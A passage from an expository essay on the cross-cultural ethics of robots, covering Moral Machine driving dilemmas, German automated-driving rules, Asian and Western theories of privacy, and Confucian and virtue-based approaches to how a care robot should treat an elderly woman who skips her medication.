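Changing the consequences raises the rate by 20 points in both rows, so C is 0.20. Changing the norm raises it by 40 points in both columns. The model applies N only to the 80% of answers not determined by consequences, so N is 40 divided by 80, or 0.50. Neither consequences nor norms determine the remaining 40% of answers. People act in 16 of those 40 points and hold back in the other 24, so I is 24 divided by 40, or 0.60. Gawronski and Ng stress that these numbers describe patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts that produced them.

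One study they review compared 392 people in the United States and Japan. Japanese participants had a stronger preference for inaction and were less sensitive to consequences, but the two groups were about equally sensitive to norms. A second study compared new Chinese and Japanese samples with existing American data. The Japanese participants again had the strongest preference for inaction, while the Chinese and Americans did not differ on it. But the Americans were more sensitive to norms than either other group, and there was no reliable difference in sensitivity to consequences. The stronger Japanese preference for inaction was the only difference that appeared in both studies.

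People in Japan may therefore reject trolley sacrifices partly because they are reluctant to intervene, and not because they care more about the rule against killing. The researchers in the first study had expected the difference to come from people seeing themselves as interdependent with others. But the American participants scored higher than the Japanese on both interdependence and independence, and interdependence did not predict any of the three parameters.

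Earlier American research found that people blame robots more than humans for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, compared such judgements in Japan and the United States in two experiments and found similar patterns in both countries. It would therefore be risky to conclude that a robot sold in Japan should not intervene, because people who are reluctant to intervene themselves may still expect a robot to.

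### Sparing the young and Germany's Rule 9

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 ethical rules for driverless cars, one of which conflicts with the Moral Machine players' preference for sparing the young. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 forbids "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. The commission's 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In a Technical University of Munich interview, *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, one member, Christoph Lütge, was asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He answered that it should not decide by age, physical condition or sex, because human dignity is inviolable.

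The commission agreed with most players in putting human life before animals and property (Rule 7). Rule 9 also accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", although it forbids offsetting victims against one another. One way to reconcile the two parts of Rule 9 is by when the choice is made. Before any accident, nobody knows which group they will be in, so a policy of reducing injuries lowers the risk for almost everyone. Once the brakes have failed, the car would be harming particular people to spare others.

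A defender of sparing the young could similarly argue that everyone who is old was once young, so over a whole life each person would benefit from the policy first and be disadvantaged by it later. This argument would not justify favouring women or executives, because most people outside those groups never join them. The policy would also be unfair to people who were already old when it began, and someone who believes that dignity forbids ranking lives at all would still reject it.

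Rule 9 would be a poor guide for the robot in the care home. If two residents fall, the robot should probably go first to the one with brittle bones, which means distinguishing between them by physical constitution. Making that distinction in a crash means ranking the worth of two lives, but in care it often helps identify who needs help more.

### Who played the game

The Moral Machine's players chose to take part, and many heard of it because it went viral. The site did not collect everyone's personal details, but about 20,000 people who used its classic mode answered a survey. Three-quarters of them were men, three-quarters were under 32, and 73% had been to college. They were more left-wing and less religious than the general population.

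Awad and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be almost impossible. They add that their results match established cultural groupings and economic statistics, which random noise would not do, and that their players probably resemble the people who will buy driverless cars first. Age, gender and education also had little influence on the answers, so correcting for an excess of young men would not change an AMCE of 0.49 very much.

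These replies are better evidence for the broad findings than for each country's exact position. People who play an English-language or French-language game about driverless cars may be much less typical of the population in a poor country than in Canada. This difference could create an apparent gap between countries or hide a real one. It also matters more to makers of care robots than to carmakers, because the robots' users are mostly older than the players and may not have bought the robot themselves.

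### How realistic the dilemmas are

Real cars do not detect that a pedestrian is an executive or predict with certainty that swerving will kill three people. Awad and colleagues agree that the certainty is unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. They also argue that society must decide in advance what a car should do in such accidents, even if they almost never happen.

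The German commission was more doubtful, arguing in its Rule 8 that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to program an answer that is beyond ethical question. It wanted engineers to design cars and roads so that dilemmas do not arise.

Uncertainty also changes what people choose. Gawronski and Ng describe four British experiments in which participants were less sensitive to consequences when told that outcomes "might" happen than when told that they "will" happen. The Moral Machine, which presents outcomes as certain, may therefore overstate how strongly people would want a real car to save the greater number.

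Even so, cars make less dramatic versions of these choices on every journey. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) explains how one arises when software interprets a camera image. Suppose the software calculates a 60% chance that an object is part of the street and a 40% chance that it is a dog. If overlooking a dog is twice as bad as imagining one, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for deciding "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for deciding "dog". The car should therefore treat the object as a dog. Standard software picks the likelier answer, which in effect treats all mistakes as equally bad.

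Chan and colleagues asked the public how bad various mistakes by a car's software would be and received 5,045 proposals. People who answered as passengers rated the mistakes differently from those who answered as other road users, which affected how reliably the software would detect pedestrians close to the car. A care robot's software must also weigh possible mistakes when it decides whether a shape on the floor is a fallen resident or a dropped coat. Too much caution will waste the staff's time on false alarms, but too little may leave a resident on the floor all night.

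### From preferences to rules

Even representative samples and realistic dilemmas would show only what people prefer. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue that it is a fallacy to infer from this alone what a machine ought to do. A designer could add the premise that machines should reflect the values people actually have, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject it because whole societies have condoned slavery and racism.

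They apply the point to the Moral Machine by imagining a culture that values the members of a minority less. A car that followed that culture's preferences would be biased against the minority. The Moral Machine's dilemmas never mention race, but leaving it out was itself an ethical choice about which preferences should count. The same question arises about the attributes the designers included. If players spared executives over homeless people out of prejudice, the strength of their preference for sparing children does not by itself show that it has a better basis.

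Kim, Donaldson and Hooker also consider whether following people's preferences might be right because it produces the most good overall. They answer that a preference is at best a rough sign of what would benefit people, since it may come from personal desires or prejudice.

Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but should know when they are going against it. A government that forbids cars from favouring children will have to explain why, and they predict a strong backlash when such a car kills a child. This answers the charge of fallacy, because it is a claim about what the public will accept, not about what is right. So counting survey responses cannot settle whether a car should favour children. That requires an argument about children, such as how much of their lives they stand to lose.

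## Privacy: what it protects and who may know what

A care-home robot can go first to the resident with brittle bones only if somebody has told it about her condition. Robots that look after people need private information about them, so makers have to decide what a robot should learn and with whom it may share that information. A robot can also violate someone's privacy by watching, interrupting or touching them against their wishes, even if it never shares what it knows.

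### Four kinds of privacy

Many philosophers define privacy as control over information about oneself. The woman in the medication case loses some of this control if the robot tells her son about the tablets, or if its maker uses recordings of her voice to train a new model. In *Philosophical Foundations of Privacy*, the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom (2009) reports W. A. Parent's objection that someone who freely reveals everything to people she trusts still has control but may have little privacy. He also describes Jim Moor's view that nobody can now control all the electronic information about themselves, so protecting privacy means giving access only to the right people, for the right purposes. On this view, a technician who is allowed to open the robot's logs to repair it would violate the woman's privacy by reading them out of curiosity, even without learning anything new.

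Freedom from observation is a separate matter, because people can mind being watched even if the observer stores nothing and tells nobody. For instance, Dori's use of joint coordinates in the bathroom hides the man from other people but not from the robot.

Solitude means being left alone, and a robot can disturb it without recording anything. A robot with no camera or microphone might remind a woman to take her tablets at eight every morning, and could interrupt her while she is praying or crying over an old letter. An hour when the robot stays silent or a door it cannot open would help her, but encrypting its data would not.

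The last kind of privacy is control over who may touch one's body or enter one's home. A robot breaches it if it lifts the woman's sleeve to measure her blood pressure before she has agreed, or if a remote operator drives it into her bedroom.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that no separate right to privacy connects such cases. In her view, someone who bugs a quarrelling couple infringes their right not to be listened to, which is one of their rights over their own persons. Thomas Scanlon replied that the cases are connected, because they all involve kinds of intrusion that people want to be free from. Both would object to the bugging, so a robot maker doesn't have to settle the dispute. But treating the cases separately, as Thomson did, is a good precaution, since a remedy for one kind of intrusion often does nothing about the others.

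### Contextual integrity and its five parameters

For information, the account that fits robots best is probably contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a law-review article in 2004. People tell their doctors things that they hide from their employers, and tell their friends things that they would never mention to a doctor. It therefore makes little sense to sort facts into private and public ones. On Nissenbaum's account, privacy means that information flows in line with the norms of the setting it came from. Describing a flow requires five parameters:

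- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender, who passes it on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the type of information;
- the terms on which the sender passes it on, for example in confidence, with the subject's consent, or because a law requires it.

Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), which cites Nissenbaum, deals with robot tutors that have to criticise a student's work when other people are nearby. The student should hear the criticism, but anyone else within earshot also becomes a recipient.

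Nissenbaum presumes that a new technology violates privacy if it produces a flow of information that existing norms do not allow. That presumption can be overridden if the new flow serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Without this second step, any improvement people were not yet used to would count as a violation, and any bad custom they were used to would count as acceptable.

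### Son, doctor or manufacturer

In the medication case, four of the parameters can stay fixed while the recipient changes. The woman is the subject, the robot is the sender, and the information is that she has skipped her blood-pressure tablets for three days. The robot passes this on against her wishes, though there is no emergency and no legal duty to report it.

| Recipient | Local norms that favour telling | Local norms that count against it |
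|---|---|---|
| Son | Close relatives share news of a parent's health | A parent decides what her children hear about her health |
| Doctor | Whoever prescribes a medicine should know when the patient stops taking it | A patient decides what to tell her doctor |
| Manufacturer | People see no harm in what a distant stranger knows | A company should learn only what it needs to keep the robot working |

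Judgments about the son probably vary most. Even where people treat a parent's health as a family matter, relatives are not always entitled to know everything. *The Japanese Sense of Information Privacy* (Adams, Murata and Orito, 2009) describes Japanese relationships as a series of circles around the self. Close family are nearest, followed by a wider inner group, people who are sometimes inside that group and sometimes outside it, familiar outsiders, and finally strangers. People generally reveal less the further out they go, but they also keep some things from those closest to them. The inner family circle can include friends who are closer than relatives, so a friend next door might know more than a son in another city.

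The doctor has a better claim to the information in most places, because it concerns treatment the doctor prescribed. Adams and colleagues note that in Japan, as elsewhere, strict professional ethics govern how doctors handle what patients tell them. Local norms could still change the conclusion, because where doctors routinely discuss an older patient with her children, telling the doctor may mean telling the son.

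A manufacturer seems to have the weakest claim, but Japanese tradition complicates this. According to Adams and colleagues, people in Japan sometimes confided significant private matters to strangers, since someone they would never meet again could do little with the information. By that reasoning, an engineer in another country would be safer to tell than the son. But the reasoning does not hold for a company, which can store the information, combine it with other records and sell it. Adams and colleagues think that such networked processing has made people in Japan reconsider how safe strangers are.

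Paying for the robot would not normally give the son a right to his mother's secrets either, though it might affect the terms if she accepted the robot knowing that he would receive reports in return. The robot could also change the type of information by sending him only "Please ring your mother." That message reveals less, although a worried son might guess why it was sent.

Contextual integrity is hard to apply here because the information comes from several settings at once. A relative had paid for the robot, which observed the woman at home while monitoring a medical treatment. The norms of home, clinic and family may conflict, and none of them developed with robots in mind. The theory also covers only flows of information, so it cannot explain what is wrong with interrupting her prayers.

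### Relational selves in China and Japan

Philosophers trying to explain why norms about information differ often appeal to different ideas of what a person is. Charles Ess's *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics* contrasts two such ideas. Modern Western thought tends to treat the individual as a separate unit, while Confucian thought treats a person's identity as dependent on ties to others. On the first view, news about the woman belongs to her, and her son needs permission to have it. On the second, being his mother is part of who she is, so it is less clear that the news is hers alone.

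Ess thinks that East and West share a concern for privacy but interpret it differently. He connects the Western idea of privacy with respect for individuals as rational, self-governing citizens of a democracy, so privacy there is partly good in itself. He finds that people in Thailand, China and Hong Kong justify data protection mainly by its contribution to online trade and economic growth.

In his work on China for the special issue, Lü Yao-huai also found that people there value privacy for its results. According to Hongladarom's summary, Chinese writers justify privacy by its benefits to society as a whole and give less weight to an individual's right to it. This reasoning could still protect the woman's secret, for instance if older people would stop confiding in care robots that told their families. But it would give her no grounds to complain if telling were better for society overall.

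Lü presents Chinese attitudes to privacy as changing. The word *yinsi* once meant a shameful secret, but since the 1980s it has come to cover anything that a person would rather others did not know. The Economist's *The long march to privacy* (2006) reports that he also thought increased living space had done much to create expectations of privacy within the family. The average for city dwellers rose from 3.6 square metres in 1978 to 11.4 in 2003. Previously, parents had routinely walked into their children's rooms or read their letters. *China’s Pragmatic Privacy Law beyond APEC* (2021) cites similar changes in the countryside. The anthropologist Yunxiang Yan lived in one village from 1971 to 1979 and kept returning until 1999, by which time family members wanted more personal space and were more aware of their rights.

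The main example in Nakada and Tamura's *Japanese conceptions of privacy* (2005) is a 2004 case in which a man in a small town outside Tokyo killed his parents and elder sister. According to Hongladarom's account of the paper, the *Asahi Shimbun*, a respected national newspaper, printed photographs and a detailed map of the family's house, described relations within the family and interviewed the neighbours. Most of the students Nakada and Tamura asked saw nothing wrong with the report, saying that readers needed the background to understand the crime.

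Nakada and Tamura explain this reaction by distinguishing three worlds in which Japanese people live. *Seken* is the traditional order of everyday life. *Ikai* is a hidden world from which crime and disaster come, but also freedom and art. *Shakai* is modern society, including ideas from the West, such as the privacy of a murdered family. Someone who sees the murder as *Ikai* breaking into *Seken* wants to know how it happened in that particular house, which the bare facts cannot explain.

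A companion paper, *Privacy. An Intercultural Perspective* (Capurro, 2005), connects this with a view of the Japanese self as arising from relationships and situations. On that view, norms protect the spaces between people, and there is no permanent inner self for privacy to protect. Traditional Japanese thought would then give individual privacy little value of its own, although people live partly in *Shakai*, where private life counts for more.

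However, Capurro also points out that Western newspapers, not only the tabloids, are full of such stories, with pictures and interviews. This weakens the example, because the students' reaction would show something distinctively Japanese only if students elsewhere reacted differently to the same report. Even then, someone who accepts publicity after a murder may still expect a care robot to be discreet.

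### Face and the household in Thailand

Kitiyadisai (2005), in *Privacy rights and protection*, describes an older Thai idea of privacy that applied to the household more than to the individual. A traditional village house had one large room where the whole family cooked, ate and slept. What happened there was private from outsiders, but not from the rest of the family. People also expected outsiders to stay out of their affairs, because public exposure could make them lose face, and with it respect and influence.

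These norms do not clearly settle whether the son may know. He is family, but he no longer lives with his mother, and she may feel that she would lose face if he knew. If he lived with her, he would presumably have noticed the tablets himself. The norm of non-interference could also lead a robot to keep quiet about a beating. Kitiyadisai traces the norm to a feudal order in which the head of a household commanded everyone in it, and her examples of matters that outsiders should leave alone include quarrels and the punishment of children.

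Kitiyadisai draws on Buddhism to answer whether privacy is good in itself. In this view, nobody is born with a right to privacy, because rights are conventions that people invented in order to live together and develop themselves. People who grow too attached to rights forget that they are a means to those ends. The woman could still be protected, because Buddhism also sets out duties of respectful conduct. Her protection would depend more on how her son ought to behave towards her than on what she can claim from him.

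### Hongladarom's defence of privacy without a self

Buddhism's doctrine of no-self seems to raise a deeper problem. If there is no permanent self, it is hard to see whose privacy anyone could violate. In his introduction to the special issue, Ess suggested that the doctrine could justify giving up privacy altogether. He mentioned Japanese writers who, influenced by Pure Land Buddhism, sought salvation by revealing even their shameful thoughts.

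Hongladarom disagrees, starting from an old Buddhist dialogue. King Milinda believes in a "living principle" inside each person that sees through the eyes and hears through the ears, as someone in a palace can look out of any window. The monk Nagasena asks why, in that case, it cannot also see through the ears. Seeing depends on eyes and visible things, hearing depends on ears and sounds, and these chains of causes include no separate observer.

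The philosopher Nagarjuna distinguished two kinds of truth. It is conventionally true that Hongladarom exists and, to use Hongladarom's own example, that he weighs 76 kilograms, but it is not ultimately true that some unchanging owner ties together all his weights, thoughts and memories. Privacy and the people who need it both belong to the conventional level, so the woman can have secrets in the same ordinary sense that she can have a flat and a son.

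This shows only that privacy is possible. Hongladarom argues that it is worth protecting because of its results. Someone who secretly reads other people's messages gains an unfair power over them, and a democracy needs citizens who can think and communicate freely. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle (2021) describes his later book as recasting privacy as "a skillful means toward enlightened, democratic goals". He therefore values privacy as a means, although he doubts that the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value is fundamental. He thinks all values are instrumental, and that people call some of them intrinsic when they want them to apply everywhere.

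Hongladarom considers the obvious objection that a tool can be put aside when another works better. He replies that all values are tools, which leaves open what to do when spying would have better results. His appeal to democracy also helps little in the medication case, since a man learning about his mother's tablets does not harm democracy. The point about unfair power is more relevant. The son already pays for the robot, and if it also reports to him, he will know a great deal about his mother while she knows only what he chooses to tell her about himself.

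Hongladarom adds that people violate privacy because they lack compassion. He thinks nobody would need surveillance in a workplace where employers and employees cared about each other. Compassion is less decisive here, since a son may want the robot's report on his mother because he loves her. Compassion might still lead him to call her before he asks the robot.

The doctrine of no-self may change the reasons for privacy more than it changes what people should do. Göran Collste argued that privacy matters in every culture because every culture consists of individuals. Hongladarom objects that this assumes individuals exist as independent entities, but Collste could make the same argument about individuals who exist by convention, and Hongladarom accepts that they do. Hongladarom's recommendations for genetic databases are also close to what many defenders of individual rights would ask for.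 He says people should largely decide for themselves which information is central to them, and should be able to withdraw it unless it is completely anonymous.

Whether privacy is good in itself does not separate East from West either. Parent and another American philosopher, Charles Fried, defended privacy for what it makes possible, such as autonomy and intimacy. Capurro thinks the West is moving further in this direction. Hongladarom also cites Dan Burk's finding that Americans tend to justify privacy by its useful consequences and Europeans by individual rights. On this point, American justifications may be closer to Chinese ones than to European ones.

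### The claim that some cultures have no privacy

China Business Review's *Until recently, the concept simply didn't exist* claims that China had no concept of privacy "as the West understands it" until recently. The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote in 1946 that Japanese communities had little privacy, partly because sound passed through the thin walls of the houses. Adams and colleagues call the belief that the Japanese lacked a sense of privacy an "academic myth".

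If the claim means that a language has no general word for privacy, its speakers can still follow norms of privacy. Japanese borrowed *puraibashii* from English, but it already had *naisho* for a secret and *naimitsu* for secrecy or privacy. Chinese used a word with shameful associations. *Privacy, Face, and Social Respectability in a Digital China* (Ollier-Malaterre, 2021) distinguishes two Mandarin words that differ only in the tone of the first syllable. *Yīnsī* means hiding a shameful secret, while *yǐnsī* means something personal that one does not wish to disclose.

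The claim could also mean that people had few chances to be alone or unobserved. This was often true, but not only in Asia. Hongladarom cites Daniel Solove's description of colonial America, where couples commonly had sex in a bed they shared with their children, and mentions Roman latrines with no partitions between the seats. People who lived in crowded conditions were not necessarily indifferent to privacy either. In Japanese houses with paper walls, people who overheard something were supposed to behave as if they had not. If a couple quarreled, the rest of the household would not treat their marriage as in trouble unless one of them asked for help. Adams and colleagues compare this with upper-class British families, whose servants knew a great deal about them. A robot could similarly notice the woman's distress and not mention it until she does.

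None of the evidence from China, Japan or Thailand supports the strongest form of the claim, that a culture puts no limits on who may know or observe what. McDougall (2004), in *Privacy in Modern China*, finds well-established privacy values in both traditional and modern China, although Hongladarom cautions that the historical texts in an earlier volume McDougall co-edited describe mainly the gentry. Adams and colleagues think that Western writers misjudged Japan because they confused different kinds of privacy. These writers saw men and women bathing naked together and assumed that people so relaxed about their bodies must be equally relaxed about personal information.

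Some cultures did lack a right that individuals could assert against their own families or the state. Before writing with Adams, Orito and Murata had argued that the sense of a right to privacy is not universal. That is compatible with their later view, because a society can have strict manners about secrets without thinking that anyone has a right to keep them.

Mizutani, Dorsey and Moor (2004), in *The internet and Japanese conception of privacy*, separate a minimal conception of privacy from the richer conceptions of particular cultures. As Hongladarom explains it, the minimal conception requires only that some people have access to certain information and others do not. On this basis they can say that Japan and the West share a concern for privacy, which is a good answer to anyone who says Japan has none. But almost any group with a secret would meet this condition, so a robot cannot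 use it to decide whether sons may know what their mothers do with their tablets.

### Whether the philosophers treat nations as uniform

A critic could object that this literature replaces one stereotype with another. Its claims about "the Japanese" or "the West" often rest on a word, a religious text or a class of students. Hongladarom himself calls the contrast between an individualist West and a community-based East a stereotype, though one good enough to make his point. Thai Buddhism is also a poor guide to the views of Thai Muslims in the south of the country.

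The charge is fairer to some of these writers than to others. Kitiyadisai distinguishes villagers from educated city dwellers, and describes the anger of Muslims in the south when the government made people there register their mobile phones. The scheme applied to more than 22 million prepaid phone users across the country, and she says it made farmers, fishermen and housewives, as well as professionals, more aware of privacy. Lü attributes much of the change in China to young people. Ess (2010), in *Brave New Worlds?*, says that conceptions of self and privacy are changing in Western countries too. In the medication case, an 82-year-old and her grandson may therefore have less similar views of privacy than two teenagers in different countries.

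Collectivist cultures also differ in whom they count as the inner group. According to Adams and colleagues, the inner group in India consists of blood relatives, so a sibling may matter more than a spouse, while in Japan it extends beyond the family, for instance to colleagues. A robot that shared information with the inner group would need to tell different people in each country.

The few data in this debate also raise doubts about the central explanation. For *Japanese Feeling for Privacy* (2004), Tamura surveyed people online in Japan, expecting those who were more individualistic, or saw themselves as more independent, to care more about privacy. Neither trait was associated with concern for privacy, but how people saw their relations with others, including breaches of reciprocity, was. A survey within one country cannot explain differences between countries, but it is a reason not to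 assume that people who value their families highly care less about privacy.

### Comparing countries on robots and privacy

In a more recent study of robots, Londoño and colleagues found that caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile worried about privacy and confidentiality. The American discussion referred to the rules that protect health information. Caregivers in Mexico and Chile generally did not connect the worry with particular laws, and spoke more often about relationships and the social and emotional circumstances in which a robot would work. They may have been expressing a similar concern in less legal terms. But these are qualitative findings about what professionals and other carers chose to raise, and they do not show whether a carer in Chile would be more willing than one in Texas to let a robot share private information with the son of the person being cared for.

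A comparison of attitudes to robots can also leave privacy out. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) reports an online survey that measured how far people accepted the presence of an autonomous cleaning robot. The final sample, which excluded people who failed attention checks, had 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. Only five in each country were 75 or older. Acceptance is a poor measure of privacy norms, because someone could be happy to share a railway station with the robot and still object to being filmed by it.

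A more direct test would adapt the Moral Machine's method, using short stories in which a robot passes on information and randomly varying the recipient, the type of information and the terms. Suppose, for example, that 30% of people in one country would accept the robot passing on health information to the son, 70% to the doctor and 5% to the manufacturer. In a second country, the figures are 60%, 40% and 5%. The average is 35% in both, so a survey about robots passing on health information "to others" might find no difference. Yet a robot that told the doctor but not the son would follow the majority view on both recipients in the first country and go against it on both in the second.

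These numbers are invented, so the real gaps could be larger or smaller. The experiment should also include a version in which the woman agrees to the report beforehand. If nearly everyone in both countries then accepted reports to the doctor and the son, a robot could avoid most of the disagreement by asking her first. That would not settle what the robot should do if she says no.

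## Virtues: what a good robot does and what it does to our character

If the woman says no, the question of how the robot should treat her remains, and one way to answer it is to ask what an honest, kind and loyal helper would do. This approach raises the questions of whether a robot can have virtues or only imitate them, and whether living with one makes people better or worse. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. A robot that feels nothing might still teach a boy patience, and one that never loses its temper might leave his father less able to put up with people who do.

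### Whether a robot can have virtues

For Aristotle, a virtue is a settled disposition to feel and act well. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only for fear of losing customers is not yet honest, because an honest person values fair dealing for its own sake. By this standard, a robot would need motives of its own to be honest. Without them, its truthful answers would show only that its makers had designed it well.

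Confucians may be more willing to accept a robot as a person. *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) quotes the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who says that in Confucianism people have to achieve personhood through their conduct. A robot that took on ethically relevant roles and duties could then achieve it too. But filling a role well is demanding. *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2021) explains that a truly caring nurse feels her patients' suffering as well as following rules.

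For some purposes an imitation of virtue is good enough. The woman's secret is as safe with a robot programmed to keep it as with one that keeps it out of loyalty. But if she wants somebody to care whether she lives or dies, the imitation gives her nothing and may deceive her. It may also fail in situations the designers did not foresee, where an honest person could still work out what honesty required.

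### One word for several dispositions

The main ethical traditions describe virtue differently. Aristotle connected it with flourishing and thought people use practical wisdom to judge how much to do or feel in each case. Confucians give a central place to *ren* (benevolence or humaneness) and to *li*, the rituals and manners through which people express it. They think people acquire virtue by observing others, reflecting and practising, so a father learns to be a good father from dealing with his daughter rather than from books.

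In Buddhist ethics, virtues such as compassion, generosity and equanimity reduce suffering and weaken greed, hatred and delusion. The intention behind an act matters a great deal. Following the doctrine of no-self, Buddhists aim to become less attached to the self rather than perfect it.

Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical ideas according to which people become persons through their relationships with others. *The Ubuntu Robot* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) quotes the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti: "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am". Individuals still exist in this view, but they learn their duties and privileges from other people and owe the community solidarity.

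By the standards of all four traditions, the robot in the medication case should care for the woman, but "care" means something different in each. The table simplifies the traditions, each of which has internal disputes.

| Tradition | What "care" means | What it suggests for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian | Wanting her good for her own sake, in the right measure | Remind her enough to help, but do not nag |
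| Confucian | Concern that is strongest for those closest, in a form that suits the relationship | Her son owes her more than a neighbour does |
| Buddhist | Compassion for anyone who suffers, without possessiveness | Ask what she is afraid of, whoever she is |
| Ubuntu | Keeping her within a community whose members support one another | Bring relatives and neighbours into her daily life |

"Respect" is just as ambiguous. Many people would say that respecting the woman means letting her decide about her own tablets. In Confucian filial ethics, respect is closer to reverence for a parent. Confucius complained in the *Analects*, the record of his sayings, that people of his day called it filial merely to feed their parents, although they fed their dogs and horses too. This reverence is compatible with urging her to take her medicine every morning. If a maker surveyed customers in two countries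 and found that both wanted a "respectful" robot, it still wouldn't know whether the robot should urge her or leave the decision to her.

*Technology and the Virtues* (2016), by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, is the best-known attempt to find common ground between ethical traditions. It compares Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics. Vallor argues that all three share a way of becoming good, without claiming that their lists of virtues agree. People practise until good conduct becomes a habit, examine themselves, learn to notice what matters in a situation and gradually widen their concern for others. From this she develops twelve virtues for living with new technology: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and a practical wisdom that unites the rest. She thinks people need adaptable characters more than they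 need fixed rules, because nobody can predict what new technologies will do.

Vallor's case is more convincing for the shared practice than for her list of twelve virtues. The list includes "care", and two people who accept the list could still understand that word in any of the ways in the table. Her virtues are also meant for people, so a robot that displayed all twelve might do its owner no good if the owner had fewer occasions to practise them.

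### Confucian roles for robots

The most developed proposal for building a non-Western ethics into robots comes from Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and their colleagues, who worked together at the Colorado School of Mines. They rely on Confucian role ethics, which derives duties and virtues from the roles people have in relationships, such as child, parent, teacher or colleague. Some scholars instead interpret Confucian ethics as a kind of virtue ethics, and others as an ethics of care.

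Classical Confucianism has five model relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, think that only friendship clearly applies to robots, so they suggest a new set of five:

- owner and owned robot, such as an elderly person and her service robot;
- supervisor and subordinate, such as an employee who gives a robot a cleaning job;
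- expert and novice, such as a robot tutor and a child;
- teammates, such as an astronaut and a robot repairing something together;
- friends, such as a child in hospital and a companion robot.

To let a robot reason with roles, Williams and colleagues write each norm as a relationship and conditions that together lead to an action. For example, if X is a police officer and Y is a driver, and X is on duty and Y is speeding, then X can give Y a ticket. A similar norm might say that if the robot is the woman's carer and she has missed three doses, it should ask her why. If the robot were only her chess partner, it might not be appropriate to ask. The robot can also work out roles from facts. If one person teaches a course and another is enrolled in it, they are teacher and student. Since the robot may be mistaken about any of this, the team attaches a lower and an upper probability to each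 part of a norm. A robot might put the probability that the man at the door is her son between 60% and 90%.

This makes the robot's reasoning easy to inspect, but the result depends on who assigns the roles. The son paid for the robot, so he may be its owner, while his mother thinks of it as a friend. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu has drafted three Confucian rules for robots, and the first requires a robot to fulfil its assigned role. If the son has assigned the robot to keep him informed, it must report his mother to him. The other two rules require a robot to avoid doing what people would most hate when it has an alternative, and to help people improve morally but not help them do wrong. Williams and colleagues doubt that a robot could run directly on such ambiguous rules, but they think designers could use them to judge how a finished robot behaves.

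Roles could also offer an alternative to giving robots rights. According to Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?*, the researcher Kim proposes treating robots as bearers of "rites", or role obligations.

### When a robot should rebuke someone

A polite robot can inadvertently do moral harm. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which people read about or watched someone ordering a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two computers. The robot asked only which one the person meant. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to think that the robot considered the act permissible, and to consider it permissible themselves. These preliminary results suggest that a robot cannot stay neutral just by sticking to practical questions.

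Zhu and colleagues conclude that a robot should sometimes blame people, even when this is rude. A good Confucian friend has a duty to speak up when someone is going wrong, and Confucius distrusted people with "a clever tongue and fine appearance", so they reject the popular idea that Confucians will say anything to keep the peace. A robot's rebuke may remind people not to treat others as they would hate to be treated. It may also develop what Mencius, an early follower of Confucius, called the heart of shame, an inborn tendency that can grow into righteousness. In time, people should learn to question their own conduct without the robot's help.

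Three conditions limit this duty. The robot should speak before the person acts, because blame afterwards does less good. It should speak only if it expects the person to reflect, so it needs some idea of what they think and feel. It should take more responsibility for people it knows well than for strangers.

The robot then has to choose its words. The team compared several ways for a robot instructor to respond to a request to help someone cheat:

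| | As a question | As a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a rule | "Wouldn't that be cheating?" | "That would be cheating and cheating is wrong. I won't tell you." |
| Appeal to a role | "Would a good instructor do that?" | "A good instructor wouldn't do that. I won't tell you." |

A robot can rebuke someone gently or bluntly. If a friend makes an improper request, it could ask, "Would you be a good friend if you did that?", which invites reflection. Or it could say, "You are a bad friend for asking me to do that!", which shows more commitment to the friendship and probably stings more. Zhu and colleagues accept that a son's rebuke may not work on his father, and that Confucians may not encourage it, because of their unequal power. A robot in a junior role would therefore do better to ask a question, while one in the role of friend or teacher could be blunter. The wording should also fit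 the offence. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) note that people expect robots to respond in proportion to what someone has done, although it is not obvious which forms of politeness would do this.

None of this justifies the robot in scolding the woman about her tablets. People scold someone they think is doing wrong, and an 82-year-old who stops taking a medicine may simply be making a decision about her own body. The robot would have better grounds for scolding her if she asked it to tell her doctor, falsely, that she had taken the tablets.

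### Whether a robot's advice improves anyone

There is little evidence that such language works. *Robots as Moral Advisors* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people could cheat in a die-rolling game. Before the game, a human or a small humanoid robot called Nao gave some of them advice based on duty, virtue or Confucian roles. The Confucian advice reduced cheating when the human gave it, but none of the robot's advice did.

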